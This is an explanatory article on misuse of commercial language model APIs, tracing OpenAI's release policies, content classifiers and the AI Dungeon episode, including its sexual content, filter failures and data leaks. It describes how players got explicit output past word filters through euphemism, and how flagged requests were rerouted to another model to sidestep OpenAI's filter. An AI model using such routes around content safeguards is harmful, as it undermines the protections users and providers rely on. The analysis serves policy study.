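# Unintended and harmful uses of commercial language model APIs

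## What a model API is and why OpenAI chose to sell access through one

A large language model is a program that continues text, for example by answering a question or adding to an unfinished story. Training one is expensive and running one takes specialised hardware, so most companies that want a language model in their product rent somebody else's through an application programming interface, or API. The company's software sends text over the internet to the firm that runs the model and gets text back. The company pays for the text sent in both directions, which is measured in tokens of about three quarters of an English word each.

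OpenAI (2020) announced its API on 11 June 2020 and described it as a general-purpose "text in, text out" interface for almost any task in English. Anthropic, Google and others now sell access in much the same way. Customers have used these APIs to build tutoring tools, search engines and programming assistants, but also sexual role-play games, artificial girlfriends and spam generators. The models' makers had not anticipated some of these uses and had forbidden others. How much a maker can do about them depends on what it can see, which depends on the route a message takes.

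### One request, from the end user to the model and back

In a hypothetical app for practising Spanish, a learner orders food from Marta, a fictional waitress in Seville, and then starts making advances toward her. The learner is the end user, the company that built the app is the developer, and the company whose model writes Marta's lines, such as OpenAI, is the provider.

The learner's message goes first to the developer's server. Software there puts a system prompt before the message. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the learner normally never sees. Here the instructions are to play Marta, keep to simple Spanish, and correct mistakes gently. The software also adds the earlier part of the conversation, then sends everything to OpenAI with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill.

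The model receives all of this as text, and OpenAI trains its models to rank the instructions in it by their source. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank the developer's, and the developer's outrank the user's. A few of OpenAI's rules are hard limits that no customer can lift, but many more are defaults that apply until someone asks for something else. So if the developer wrote that Marta stays professional, the model should deflect the advance. If the system prompt doesn't cover the subject, the model falls back on its defaults. OpenAI concedes that the model rarely has full information about the user's situation or intent, or any information about the safeguards outside it. For example, an adult and a thirteen-year-old can send the model identical messages.

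A content classifier, a separate model that sorts text or images into categories, may also process the text. OpenAI offers developers one for free. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, including "sexual", "sexual/minors" and "violence/graphic", and the developer can request scores for both the learner's message and Marta's reply. The classifier does not block anything, so the model still generates its reply and the developer's own code has to decide whether to show it. If the app displays Marta's reply as it is generated, the learner may have read it before the scores arrive, because they come only once the reply is complete. The classifier can also flag a refusal because it discusses the thing refused.

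The classifier's scores also vary by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports test results as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, recall is the share of items deserving a flag that the classifier caught, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The classifier scored 0.950 for sexual text, 0.872 for sexual text involving minors and 0.637 for threatening harassment. The tests used public data available in 2024, not live traffic. This kind of score also tends to fall when a category is rare in the test set, so the gaps between scores don't reliably show which categories are harder to classify. Still, the classifier did worse on sexual text involving minors, where misses do the most harm, than on sexual text in general.

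Some developers do not deal with the provider directly. They hold an account with an intermediary such as OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from many customers on to the models of many providers. With all four parties in place, their powers look roughly like this:

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | Own messages and the replies, rarely the system prompt | The wording of the messages | Only their own use |
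| Developer | The whole conversation, the classifier scores, whatever it asked for at sign-up | The system prompt, the filters, the choice of model, who may log in | Any reply before it appears, and any end user |
| Intermediary | Text in transit and the developer's account | Which provider handles the request | Any developer's account |
| Provider | The text that arrives and the account that sent it | The model and the usage policy (its published rules) | Any customer's account, and with it everyone behind that account |

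### Why the provider knows an account and not a person

OpenAI can usually read the conversation with Marta. By default, it keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these can include prompts, replies and the output of its classifiers. Some customers get permission to keep their content out of the logs, and they are then responsible for making their users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI still scans images and files for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and keeps suspected images for human review, whatever the customer's settings.

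Reading a conversation doesn't tell OpenAI who is in it. The learner signed up with the developer, who may have asked for a name, an email address or nothing, and OpenAI has only the developer's account. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers send a "safety identifier" with each request. The developer makes the identifier by hashing the user's name or email address, which turns it into a string that is the same every time but can't simply be converted back. This lets OpenAI distinguish one person who sent forty flagged messages from forty people who sent one each. According to OpenAI, developers benefit too, because one user's misuse is then less likely to disrupt access for their whole organisation.

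Some developers deliberately withhold their users' identities from model providers. The search company DuckDuckGo runs Duck.ai, a chat service that offers models from several providers. According to DuckDuckGo's *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, the company removes personal metadata such as IP addresses, so requests reach OpenAI and Anthropic as if DuckDuckGo had sent them. The providers have also agreed to delete prompts and replies immediately, with limited exceptions. Anthropic, for example, may keep chats when necessary to combat malicious use. These measures protect users' privacy, but they also leave the provider able to warn or ban only DuckDuckGo.

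An intermediary such as OpenRouter adds another layer between the developer and the model's provider. OpenRouter records metadata for every request, such as the number of tokens, but for most models it keeps the text only if the customer opts in or its screening flags possible CSAM. Developers can send it an identifier for each end user. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that the service incorporates this identifier into a hashed identity before passing the request on, and never forwards the original. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, now require the company's prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An ordinary app with a model inside it, like the Spanish tutor, does not need approval.

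### Four kinds of use that people confuse

Whether a provider intended a use, whether its rules allow it, whether the law allows it and whether it hurts anyone are separate questions, and the answers often differ. An unintended use is therefore not necessarily "misuse".

Many unplanned uses are harmless. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) mentions customers who used the API to summarize large volumes of written feedback, which had not been feasible before. Unexpected uses like this are a large part of the appeal of a general-purpose interface.

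Other uses are lawful but against the provider's rules. Political campaigning is legal in any democracy, yet OpenAI (2021) prohibited campaign content on its API, and its 2026 rules still ban campaigning. A provider can also change its rules when the law has not changed. In February 2021 OpenAI said that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts. Its 2026 rules forbid spam but do not ban such generators, so the same program could have gone from forbidden to allowed.

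Some uses that the provider permits still do harm. In 2022, OpenAI gave the example of fully automated copywriting, which can be good for the people producing content but bad for "the information ecosystem as a whole". It gave no measurement of this harm. Providers have difficulty measuring such harm because it happens after the reply leaves the API and affects people who had no part in the sale.

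Some uses are crimes, the clearest being producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI bans this and reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects such reports.

The learner flirting with Marta could fall under more than one of these descriptions. If the learner is an adult, flirting with an invented waitress is lawful in most places. It may still break the provider's rules, which differ between companies and change over time, and it could harm some learners. If the learner is thirteen, OpenAI's current rules forbid sexual role-play, and the developer may also have a legal problem. The provider often cannot tell from the text which case it is, and has little other information.

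### What OpenAI expected to go wrong, 2018–2019

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It was founded out of concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the spring of 2018 it set out its principles in a Charter. Clark (2018) attached the recently published text to testimony given on OpenAI's behalf to the US House of Representatives on 18 April.

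In the Charter, OpenAI promised not to help anyone use AI in ways that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". It said its primary fiduciary duty, like a trustee's duty to a beneficiary, was to humanity. It expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise its commitment to benefit everyone. The Charter doesn't mention customers or products. It also gives no test for deciding when a use is harmful, so it would have been little help to an OpenAI reviewer assessing a difficult application.

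In the Charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. It quoted that line in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and declined to release it in full. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses OpenAI had in mind: people might generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. The discussion around the list is mostly about disinformation and mentions political actors who were already manipulating online debate. OpenAI allowed for other applications it could not yet anticipate, but the post does not mention sexual content or companionship.

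OpenAI first released a much smaller version with 117 million parameters instead of the full model. Under what it called staged release, it would publish the models one size at a time, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones only with partners in AI and security research. It considered the 345-million-parameter version riskier than the first, but thought that many others could already train something similar, which made withholding it less useful. OpenAI had released the full model publicly by the end of the year.

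OpenAI (2024) later explained that it had become confident enough to release everything because it did not observe significant misuse. This is weak evidence of how much misuse occurred, because GPT-2 was an open-weight release, meaning that anyone could download the trained parameters and run the model on their own computer, and OpenAI could not see what they did with it. OpenAI's own list of considerations in May 2019 included inferences about "unobservable uses". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading the company to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from what people do with them. Altman is probably right about GPT-2, which was a weak model by later standards. But a company can learn from what people do with a system only if it has some way to observe them, which it does not have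 when they download the weights and run the model themselves.

### Three reasons for an API, June 2020

OpenAI was also under financial pressure. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". It said it would instead license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company could license any given technology but did not have to, and that it would refuse wherever licensing conflicted with its mission.

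Eleven months later, OpenAI launched a product, an API that gave customers access to models from the GPT-3 family, the much more capable successors to GPT-2. It opened as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), and early participants included Reddit and the study-aid company Quizlet.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the model rather than publishing it as it had eventually published GPT-2. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations apart from big companies could run such large models, so an API would make them available to smaller ones. An API would also let OpenAI respond to misuse by adjusting or withdrawing a customer's access, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. The current announcement includes changes from September 2020, but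 the argument about misuse dates from the launch, when VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted it.

The argument from misuse holds up well. In 2024 OpenAI described how it and Microsoft had disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, OpenAI pointed out, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without using OpenAI's systems. The technical point is sound, though OpenAI had an interest in making it, since it sells access to closed models and was addressing a US government agency that was weighing policy on open ones. The example doesn't show how readily a provider will cut off good customers.

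Earning revenue and limiting misuse are both reasons to sell access through an API, but they can conflict. A provider that charges by the token earns more from an app whose users talk for hours than from one whose users ask one question a day. When it refuses a customer on safety grounds, it loses income meant to pay for safety work. This hardly matters with spammers and hackers, who are a liability however much they spend. The conflict is harder to resolve when a product is popular and lawful but makes someone at the provider uneasy.

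OpenAI partly answered this in its 2022 review, where it argued that safety and commercial value often go together. Developers overwhelmingly preferred the company's InstructGPT models, which it had fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to follow users' intentions, even though the work had begun as long-term safety research with no commercial purpose. OpenAI admitted that safety and commercial value would not always coincide and said it was committed to investing in safety even where it cost money. The InstructGPT case is good evidence about customers who want a better-behaved model, but it has little bearing on a customer whose users want what the provider would rather not supply.

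The point about size also had a weakness, though it took longer to appear. The point held only until somebody gave away a comparable model that smaller firms could afford to run. A customer whom OpenAI turned down could then build the same product on that model.

### The first controls

During the private beta, developers had to apply to OpenAI for access to its API and wait for approval. By September 2020, and for some time after, they also had to pass a "production review" before launching a finished application. OpenAI asked whether it currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. The company said it would cut off applications that caused or were meant to cause physical, emotional or psychological harm. It would also cut off those with too few guardrails against misuse by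 end users, which made developers responsible from the start for people OpenAI could not identify.

Open-endedness was a key factor in the review. OpenAI considered an application especially prone to misuse if it let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. A developer could make the application more acceptable by having a human check the output, restricting who could use it, filtering the replies, keeping the model to a set topic or limiting the length of inputs and outputs. The Spanish tutor would have had a decent case for approval if Marta discussed only the menu.

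In addition to the review, OpenAI set numerical limits. A token quota caps the total text a customer can run through the model, a rate limit caps how much the customer can send in a given time, and a maximum output length caps each reply. The length cap was a response to fears from 2019. People had written long misleading articles by hand for earlier influence operations, so OpenAI reasoned that it should stop the model from producing long articles. A pilot study later showed that these caps had little effect on violations, though OpenAI still advises developers to limit output.

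Quotas and rate limits make more sense against spam, which depends on volume, than against role-play, which is mostly one person having one long conversation. The production review had a different gap because it assessed a developer's plans before any end user had typed anything. One of the first products to run on GPT-3 was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose main appeal was that players could type whatever they wanted.

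## AI Dungeon and the ban on erotica, 2019–2021

AI Dungeon predates OpenAI's API. Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, built the first version at a hackathon in the spring of 2019. He had been playing Dungeons & Dragons, in which a dungeon master decides what happens when the players try something, and wanted a program to do that job. Players of 1970s text adventures such as Zork typed simple commands like "Go west" (*AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons*, Publishers Weekly, 2020), and those games could respond only to commands their programmers had planned for. Walton had GPT-2 write the responses instead. He used the smallest version of GPT-2, and much of its output was barely coherent. Aaron Reed's history of the game, *2019: A.I. Dungeon*, reproduces a session in which one of the player's options involves an attack with a slice of bread.

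In November 2019 OpenAI released the full-sized GPT-2. Walton put it into the game, replaced the menu of options with a box where players could type anything, and released the new version in December. About 100,000 people played it in the first week. Every new session copied five gigabytes of model files between servers, which cost 30 or 40 cents. A university laboratory was paying the bill, which reached $50,000 within three days. Walton took the game offline, founded a company called Latitude with his brother Alan, and turned the game into a commercial product with subscriptions. By February 2020 it had more than a million players.

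Because the game ran on a downloaded copy of GPT-2, OpenAI had no say in any of this and saw none of the stories.

### How a story could turn sexual

Players found out almost at once that the game could write sex scenes. Some were delighted. Others complained that the sex arrived uninvited, for instance when they tried to travel by mounting a dragon, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Within days of the launch Walton acknowledged on Reddit that several players had sent in examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". In the early months players also posted warnings that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. (Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) dates the trouble to the arrival of GPT-3, but the first complaints came about seven months before that.)

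The game's design made this likely. On each turn, AI Dungeon sent the model the player's new line and the recent part of the story, which in later versions meant the last eight exchanges. The passage the model wrote then became part of its input for the next turn. If an ambiguous verb led to one suggestive sentence, that sentence made a sexual continuation more probable on the next turn, even if the player had typed nothing sexual. Players could undo or edit a passage, or request a different one, but if they just played on, the story tended to continue in the same direction.

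The training text mattered too. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and Walton then fine-tuned it on multiple-choice stories scraped from a website called ChooseYourStory. The site's writers were upset when they found out, and Reed reports that they later noticed some of their characters' names appearing suspiciously often in AI Dungeon stories. If names carried over from the fine-tuning text, other content could have too. In its later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude admits that players discovered "unsafe data" in its fine-tuning set and that it should have screened the data. It removed the material and trained a new model. It then concluded that OpenAI's base model also contained unsafe data, and the game continued to produce unsafe content. Latitude doesn't describe the data or give amounts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the problem came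 from its own training and how much from OpenAI's.

A journalist for *Utah Business* switched off the game's "safe mode" and started an adventure as a princess rescuing her kingdom. The story soon became extremely graphic, and the journalist concluded that most of the explicit text came from the model, not the players. This is one person's impression, but it fits how the game worked, since a player could type half a suggestive sentence and get back a detailed paragraph. An explicit story in Latitude's files was therefore poor evidence of what its player had wanted.

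Latitude's early remedies were word filters. Safe mode removed output containing certain words, and some players found that it improved the erotica because the model used analogies and euphemisms instead. The company also tried a filter that replaced "rape" with "respect", but later dropped it.

### OpenAI's showcase customer

In mid-2020 Latitude moved its paying players to a model based on GPT-3, called Dragon. This time OpenAI was closely involved. Walton's announcement, *AI Dungeon: Dragon Model Upgrade*, describes several weeks of collaboration, including fine-tuning on data from the game. Stories now stayed coherent for hundreds of turns. One veteran player told Wired that the improvement in storytelling was "heavenly" and that the new model was noticeably more creative with sex.

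OpenAI used AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what its API could do, and reported on its website that the game had more than 20,000 players a day. It also exempted Latitude from the filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content that most customers had to use. The exemption is odd because OpenAI's production review counted open-endedness against an application, and AI Dungeon was extremely open-ended. Wired gives no reason for it. An obvious guess is that the standard filters would have spoiled a game about sword fights, and that a popular game was good advertising for OpenAI.

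Latitude had no plans to police its players either. In February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company was working on ways to limit the model's pornographic output, but mainly wanted to help players avoid content they didn't want to see.

In April 2021, OpenAI found that some players were typing words that led the game to produce stories about sex with children. OpenAI said it discovered this through a new monitoring system and told Latitude to act immediately. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement. Latitude says it noticed early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it started the conversation with OpenAI. The accounts could both be true, since Latitude was looking at published stories and OpenAI at API traffic. Latitude's staff had already banned some players for this.

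Neither company has published a count of these stories. OpenAI had argued for an API partly because it would let the company respond to misuse. Yet the stories were discovered only about nine months after the game moved to GPT-3, even though players had been discussing such stories in public since the game ran on GPT-2. OpenAI could cut off Latitude's access at any time, but that was of little use until someone looked at the text.

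### What a player found in 188,000 adventures

The best evidence of what people did with AI Dungeon comes from a security flaw. On 18 April 2021, a player called AetherDevSecOps discovered that the game's upvoting function could return any story in full, including private ones, to anyone who supplied its number. Latitude had numbered the stories in sequence, so a script could request them one by one. Over a few hours the player copied every adventure created since the start of 15 April, and told Latitude the next day. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude confirms the access and concedes that it took too long to disclose it.

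According to the player's report, *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), the player collected 343,000 adventures containing 12 million actions (individual story entries). For the analysis, the player discarded everything the model had written, multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening scenarios, and any adventures beyond each user's first five. This left 188,000 adventures and 3.9 million actions typed by users.

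The player then searched these adventures for two groups of words. An adventure counted as explicit if it contained a word with only a lewd meaning. It counted only as "NSFW" (not safe for work) if it instead contained a word that was unsuitable for work but not always lewd. By this method, 31.4% of the adventures were explicit and 46.3% were NSFW, including the explicit ones.

The design has several strengths. It covers four whole days rather than stories that people chose to share. It excludes the model's text, so the model's habit of bringing up sex unprompted can't directly explain the result. The limit of five adventures keeps a few obsessive users from dominating the sample. Users also had no reason to disguise their vocabulary, because Latitude didn't introduce its new filter until a week later.

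The average adventure in the sample had about 21 typed actions, and a listed word in any one of them was enough to flag it, so an adventure with a single crude joke could count the same as one that was erotic throughout. The player called the percentages lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. The count did miss euphemisms and scenes where the model supplied all the explicit language, but it also included jokes, insults and players typing that they refused an advance, so the true figure could be lower. Determining which error was larger would have required reading a random sample of the flagged stories, and the player had deleted them all to protect their writers.

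The percentages also measure shares of adventures rather than of people. They therefore don't support the report's statement that almost half of the "userbase" was involved in NSFW stories. Nor do they support the broader claim in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* that roughly half of the game's content was porn. The count also includes no figure for sexual stories about children, the content that OpenAI had objected to.

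Even if a third of the adventures marked explicit were false alarms, about 21% of all adventures would still have had explicit sexual input from the player. Sex was one of the main things people used the game for, and OpenAI was showing the game to prospective customers.

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in the spring of 2021, wrote about the episode in the New York Times in October 2025, in an essay that also ran as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. Adler wrote that "one analysis" had found more than 30% of players' conversations to be "explicitly lewd". Adler doesn't name the analysis, but it is almost certainly the player's, because the leak report uses the same two words for the category that came to 31.4%. Adler's figure therefore has all the limits of the keyword search and isn't independent confirmation from inside OpenAI.

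### The filter and the people reading the stories

On 26 April 2021 some players began to get an error message saying that the AI didn't know what to say. Latitude had switched on a filter without telling anyone. The next day it explained that it was testing a system to prevent sexual content involving minors, including fantasy content, and that other adult material would still be allowed.

Latitude later wrote that OpenAI had let it choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. It feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down. Latitude wrote this after it had moved to other suppliers and had good reason to shift some of the blame to OpenAI, but OpenAI's own statement that it demanded immediate action gives the account some support.

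The filter worked badly. It flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop". One player told Vice that it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the word "fuck", and that in another story, about a mother, it blocked scenes as ordinary as hugging the children goodbye before work. Players also posted examples of text that it should have caught but missed. Techdirt describes the system as a blocklist, which would explain many of these errors, since a list of forbidden words has the same trouble with context as the keyword count in the leak report. The filter's mistakes had a greater effect, because they stopped people's games rather than slightly changing a percentage.

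The filter also had many chances to make mistakes. The player's trimmed sample alone held nearly a million typed actions a day. If the filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them (a hypothetical rate, since Latitude published none), a company with 20 employees would face almost a thousand false alarms daily. Latitude's first version banned accounts automatically, and the company admits that it banned some people by mistake and others for text that the model had written.

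Players were angrier that Latitude's staff would read flagged text and, if the flag looked correct, might go on to read the user's other stories. Walton said this happened in "very few cases". Players objected however rare it was, because they had written these stories for themselves. One, who used the name Mimi and claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, told Wired that the community felt betrayed. Like others, Mimi accepted that Latitude might police published stories but not private ones.

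Some players had more at stake than embarrassment. A married man told Vice that he explored sadomasochistic fantasies in the game that his wife didn't share. Another player, CabbieCat, used it to work through experiences of child sexual assault, because players could pause or rewrite a scene at any moment. A filter that flags stories containing both sex and children is bound to catch a survivor's account of abuse, and under Latitude's rules a stranger might then read it. CabbieCat compared the discovery to finding a hidden camera in the bedroom, and doubted that the company had made the changes to protect people like them.

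These objections were mostly sound. Players objected to a filter that couldn't recognise sexual stories about children, and to human readers whom nobody had told them about. Few of those quoted at the time defended such stories. But Latitude couldn't tell a correct ban from a mistaken one unless someone read the flagged text. It might have been fairer to let staff read only the flagged passage, ban nobody automatically, and tell players all this beforehand. One player also worried in a post on the first day that a ban nearly everyone accepted would gradually spread to other content, which happened at OpenAI but not at Latitude.

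A month later, players' fear about strangers came true in a way they hadn't expected. On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, the person responsible worked for Taskup, a firm that OpenAI's data-labelling vendor was using. The worker was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children, and some of that text came from AI Dungeon without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The worker also claimed to have information that could identify a player. Latitude thought the player may have typed real names and places into a story. End users can reveal who they are in what they write, even if the developer never passes on their names.

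Latitude was slow to tell its players about this as well. It blames the delay partly on its lawyers and partly on a requirement that OpenAI approve all its communications.

### Sending refused requests to another model

The game's rating on Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6 within weeks, partly because angry players set out to lower it. Some players began looking for a replacement, and a new service called NovelAI offered private storytelling on GPT-Neo, a free model that was far smaller than GPT-3 but outside OpenAI's control. Utah Business reported that NovelAI's chat server grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the product's first test release. CoreWeave, the cloud company that supplied NovelAI's computing power, later reported that the service had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers within three months.

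Some of this was surely displacement, the movement of refused demand to another model or provider. But CoreWeave was advertising its own services, and its figures don't show how many of the users came from AI Dungeon. Those who did may have left because of privacy concerns or false flags, rather than because the game had refused them anything they wanted.

After the April 2021 crisis, OpenAI required Latitude to use OpenAI's filter, which Latitude considered too strict for an adventure game. In August the two companies agreed on a new arrangement. Players' input still went through the filter, and if it passed, OpenAI's model continued the story. If the filter flagged the input, Latitude sent the request to its own model instead of blocking the player. Latitude's announcement, quoted by Techdirt, said these replies would be slower but that players would see fewer false flags and have more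 freedom.

This is the first clear case of displacement involving these APIs, because the refusal itself caused the switch to another model. Each time OpenAI's filter rejected a request, Latitude's software sent it to a different model, which OpenAI had agreed to in advance. OpenAI's model no longer wrote the scene, Latitude kept its customer, and the player still got the scene, though perhaps not as well written. Neither company published how many requests were rerouted.

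The arrangement was clearly an improvement for requests flagged by mistake, such as those about an old laptop or a ballerina's ankle. It was also an improvement for sex between adults, if one thinks OpenAI's filter was too strict. Latitude's rules still banned sexual content involving children, but Latitude was now responsible for enforcing them on the diverted requests. In the same month, it ended its staff's review of private stories, having come to agree that the practice invaded users' privacy. Its staff would therefore no longer read the requests most likely to break the rules, though Latitude could still filter them automatically.

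Latitude later changed its main supplier and rebuilt the game so it would not depend on any one supplier. Nobody at the company now moderates unpublished stories. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* describes an AI system that rates scenarios for publication and a human check for users who think the rating is wrong.

### Why OpenAI banned erotica

The agreement with Latitude covered only one customer, so OpenAI still needed a rule for anyone else who might want to build sexual products with its models, including products with no connection to children. After months of debate about users' freedom, it prohibited erotic uses altogether.

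The only detailed explanation of this decision comes from Adler's essay. Stories on AI Dungeon had included violent abductions and sex with children, and sometimes the model had started them. But according to Adler, the team was worried about how intensely people became attached to chatbots, not about erotica as such, and thought that volatile sexual exchanges could be dangerous for users who were struggling with their mental health. OpenAI did not want to be the "morality police", but it had no tools for managing erotic use safely, so it decided not to allow erotica yet.

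The lack of those tools is understandable. A classifier can recognise a sex scene from a page of text, but to tell that someone had become dependent on a character, OpenAI would have had to follow that person over weeks or months and know something about the rest of their life. It could hardly do that from a developer's API traffic.

Adler led the relevant team, so the essay is strong evidence about the debate inside OpenAI. But he wrote it from memory four years later to oppose OpenAI's plan to allow erotica again, when several deaths had made attachment to chatbots a public issue. The public record from 2021 has a different emphasis. Altman's statement was about sexual content involving children, and Latitude and its players argued mostly about filters and privacy.

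A little evidence from the time supports Adler. The married man who spoke to Vice had come to AI Dungeon from Replika, a companion chatbot, and valued both as places where he could be emotional without fear of judgement. CoreWeave wrote of NovelAI that for many players the characters became "almost like family". These are signs of attachment but not of harm, and the man said the game had been helping him. OpenAI was acting on a reasonable worry that it had no way to check, and nobody seems to have measured either attachment or harm among AI Dungeon's players.

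OpenAI probably also banned all erotica because such a rule doesn't require anyone to work out a fictional character's age. It had just watched Latitude try to block one sort of sexual story while allowing the rest, and fail publicly. Wired pointed out at the time how difficult it would be to separate the two. Adler doesn't give this as a motive, although a lack of tools for managing erotic use could easily include this difficulty.

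If attachment was the real concern, a ban on erotica was an indirect way to deal with it. Some of the people it affected had no attachment to any character and just wanted to write erotica. A lonely user, on the other hand, could talk to the same affectionate character every night for a year without triggering a filter for sexual content.

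## Misuse that OpenAI had not expected, and the end of advance approval, 2021–2022

Other uses of GPT-3 besides erotic games also surprised OpenAI. In March 2022 OpenAI reviewed its first two years of selling API access and wrote that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared for propaganda, but these actors had a much wider range of purposes. It had not anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer. Its two examples were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

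### What OpenAI had been watching for

OpenAI based its expectations about misuse on research. After the first release of GPT-2 in 2019, its staff monitored the kinds of online communities where people organise disinformation and abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports that they found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse in public forums. They also consulted professional analysts about state-backed groups. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the misuses they had in mind: misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and "social engineering pretexting" (inventing a story to trick someone into giving something away). The list does not include role-play or sexual content.

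Nearly all of these involve deceiving someone, so forums about fraud and malware are a sensible place to look for people who want to do that. But someone who wants a chatbot to act out a racist fantasy has no reason to post there, and may not think of that as misuse.

A few people did question whether OpenAI was worrying about the right things. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 that OpenAI and Stanford researchers held in October 2020. Disinformation was a major topic, though the participants disagreed about whether using a model would be cheaper than paying people to write it. One participant pointed out that nobody could anticipate everything GPT-3 might do, because it accepts any text as input. The paper's open questions include whether low-grade spam from people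 seeking profit deserves more worry than persuasive text from governments. Miles Brundage of OpenAI co-wrote both this summary and the March 2022 review.

### What the first two years of traffic showed

By 2022, OpenAI had already named spam as a possible misuse, both when it announced GPT-2 and when it launched the API, so the medical spam was probably among the uses it had expected to be rarer. The racist role-play is more likely to have been a surprise. It also raises a different question about harm, because it may have only one reader, whereas spam bothers the people who receive it. OpenAI doesn't say what harm it thought the role-play did, or whether the role-play happened inside customers' products.

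OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems mainly to address misleading political content and malware. It admitted that it had been slower to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

One of OpenAI's main safeguards, the cap on the length of each reply, also seemed to address the wrong risk. After the pilot in which the caps made little difference to violations, the company came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. OpenAI gives no figures for the pilot, and the few customers who took part probably included no propagandists. The result suggests that ordinary customers don't break the rules more often when they can generate longer text, but it is much weaker evidence about the propagandists the caps were meant to stop.

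The standard tests for language models were not much help either. The GPT-3 paper, for example, measured gender bias by giving the model openings such as "The detective was a" and checking whether a male or a female word was more likely to come next. The male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested, but that doesn't show whether the model will write a racist role-play on request. In its 2022 review, OpenAI complained that some tests were too narrow, that others lumped everything together as "toxicity", and that many used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike anything its customers wrote. It added that some left out types of output it had found to be correlated with misuse, such as erotic content.

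### What a reader can't conclude without rates

OpenAI published no misuse rates in the review. It didn't say how many accounts it had examined, how many of the hundreds of actors were spammers, or whether an "actor" was a developer, an end user or an organised group. OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers by then, so if, for example, 300 out of 30,000 had misused the API, the rate would be 1%. The rate would be far lower if the 300 were end users, since AI Dungeon alone had more than 20,000 players a day.

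The review can't show whether misuse was common or growing. It also can't show that spam and role-play were more common than propaganda, because OpenAI could count only the people it caught, and a careful propagandist is harder to catch than a spammer. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents later that year.

In August 2022, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues) described how OpenAI had built its content classifier. In a random sample of text from the company's live traffic, 3.4% fell into at least one undesired category. Sexual content was the most common, at 1.49% of the sample, followed by harassment at 0.55% and violence at 0.48%. Sexual content involving minors made up 0.24%.

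These are shares of text samples, not of users, and a sample could be labelled "undesired" without breaking any rule. A death threat in a crime novel, for example, would count as violence. The samples came only from customers who had consented to this use of their data. The researchers labelled only about 2,000 in each of three rounds, so if the percentages cover all three, the figure for minors is based on roughly 14 texts. Still, the most common category by a wide margin was one that OpenAI's early lists of misuse had left out.

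### How OpenAI built its classifier

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), its models were producing 4.5 billion words a day by March 2021. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed about 37,500 people to read each day's output once. It needed software to select which text people should review.

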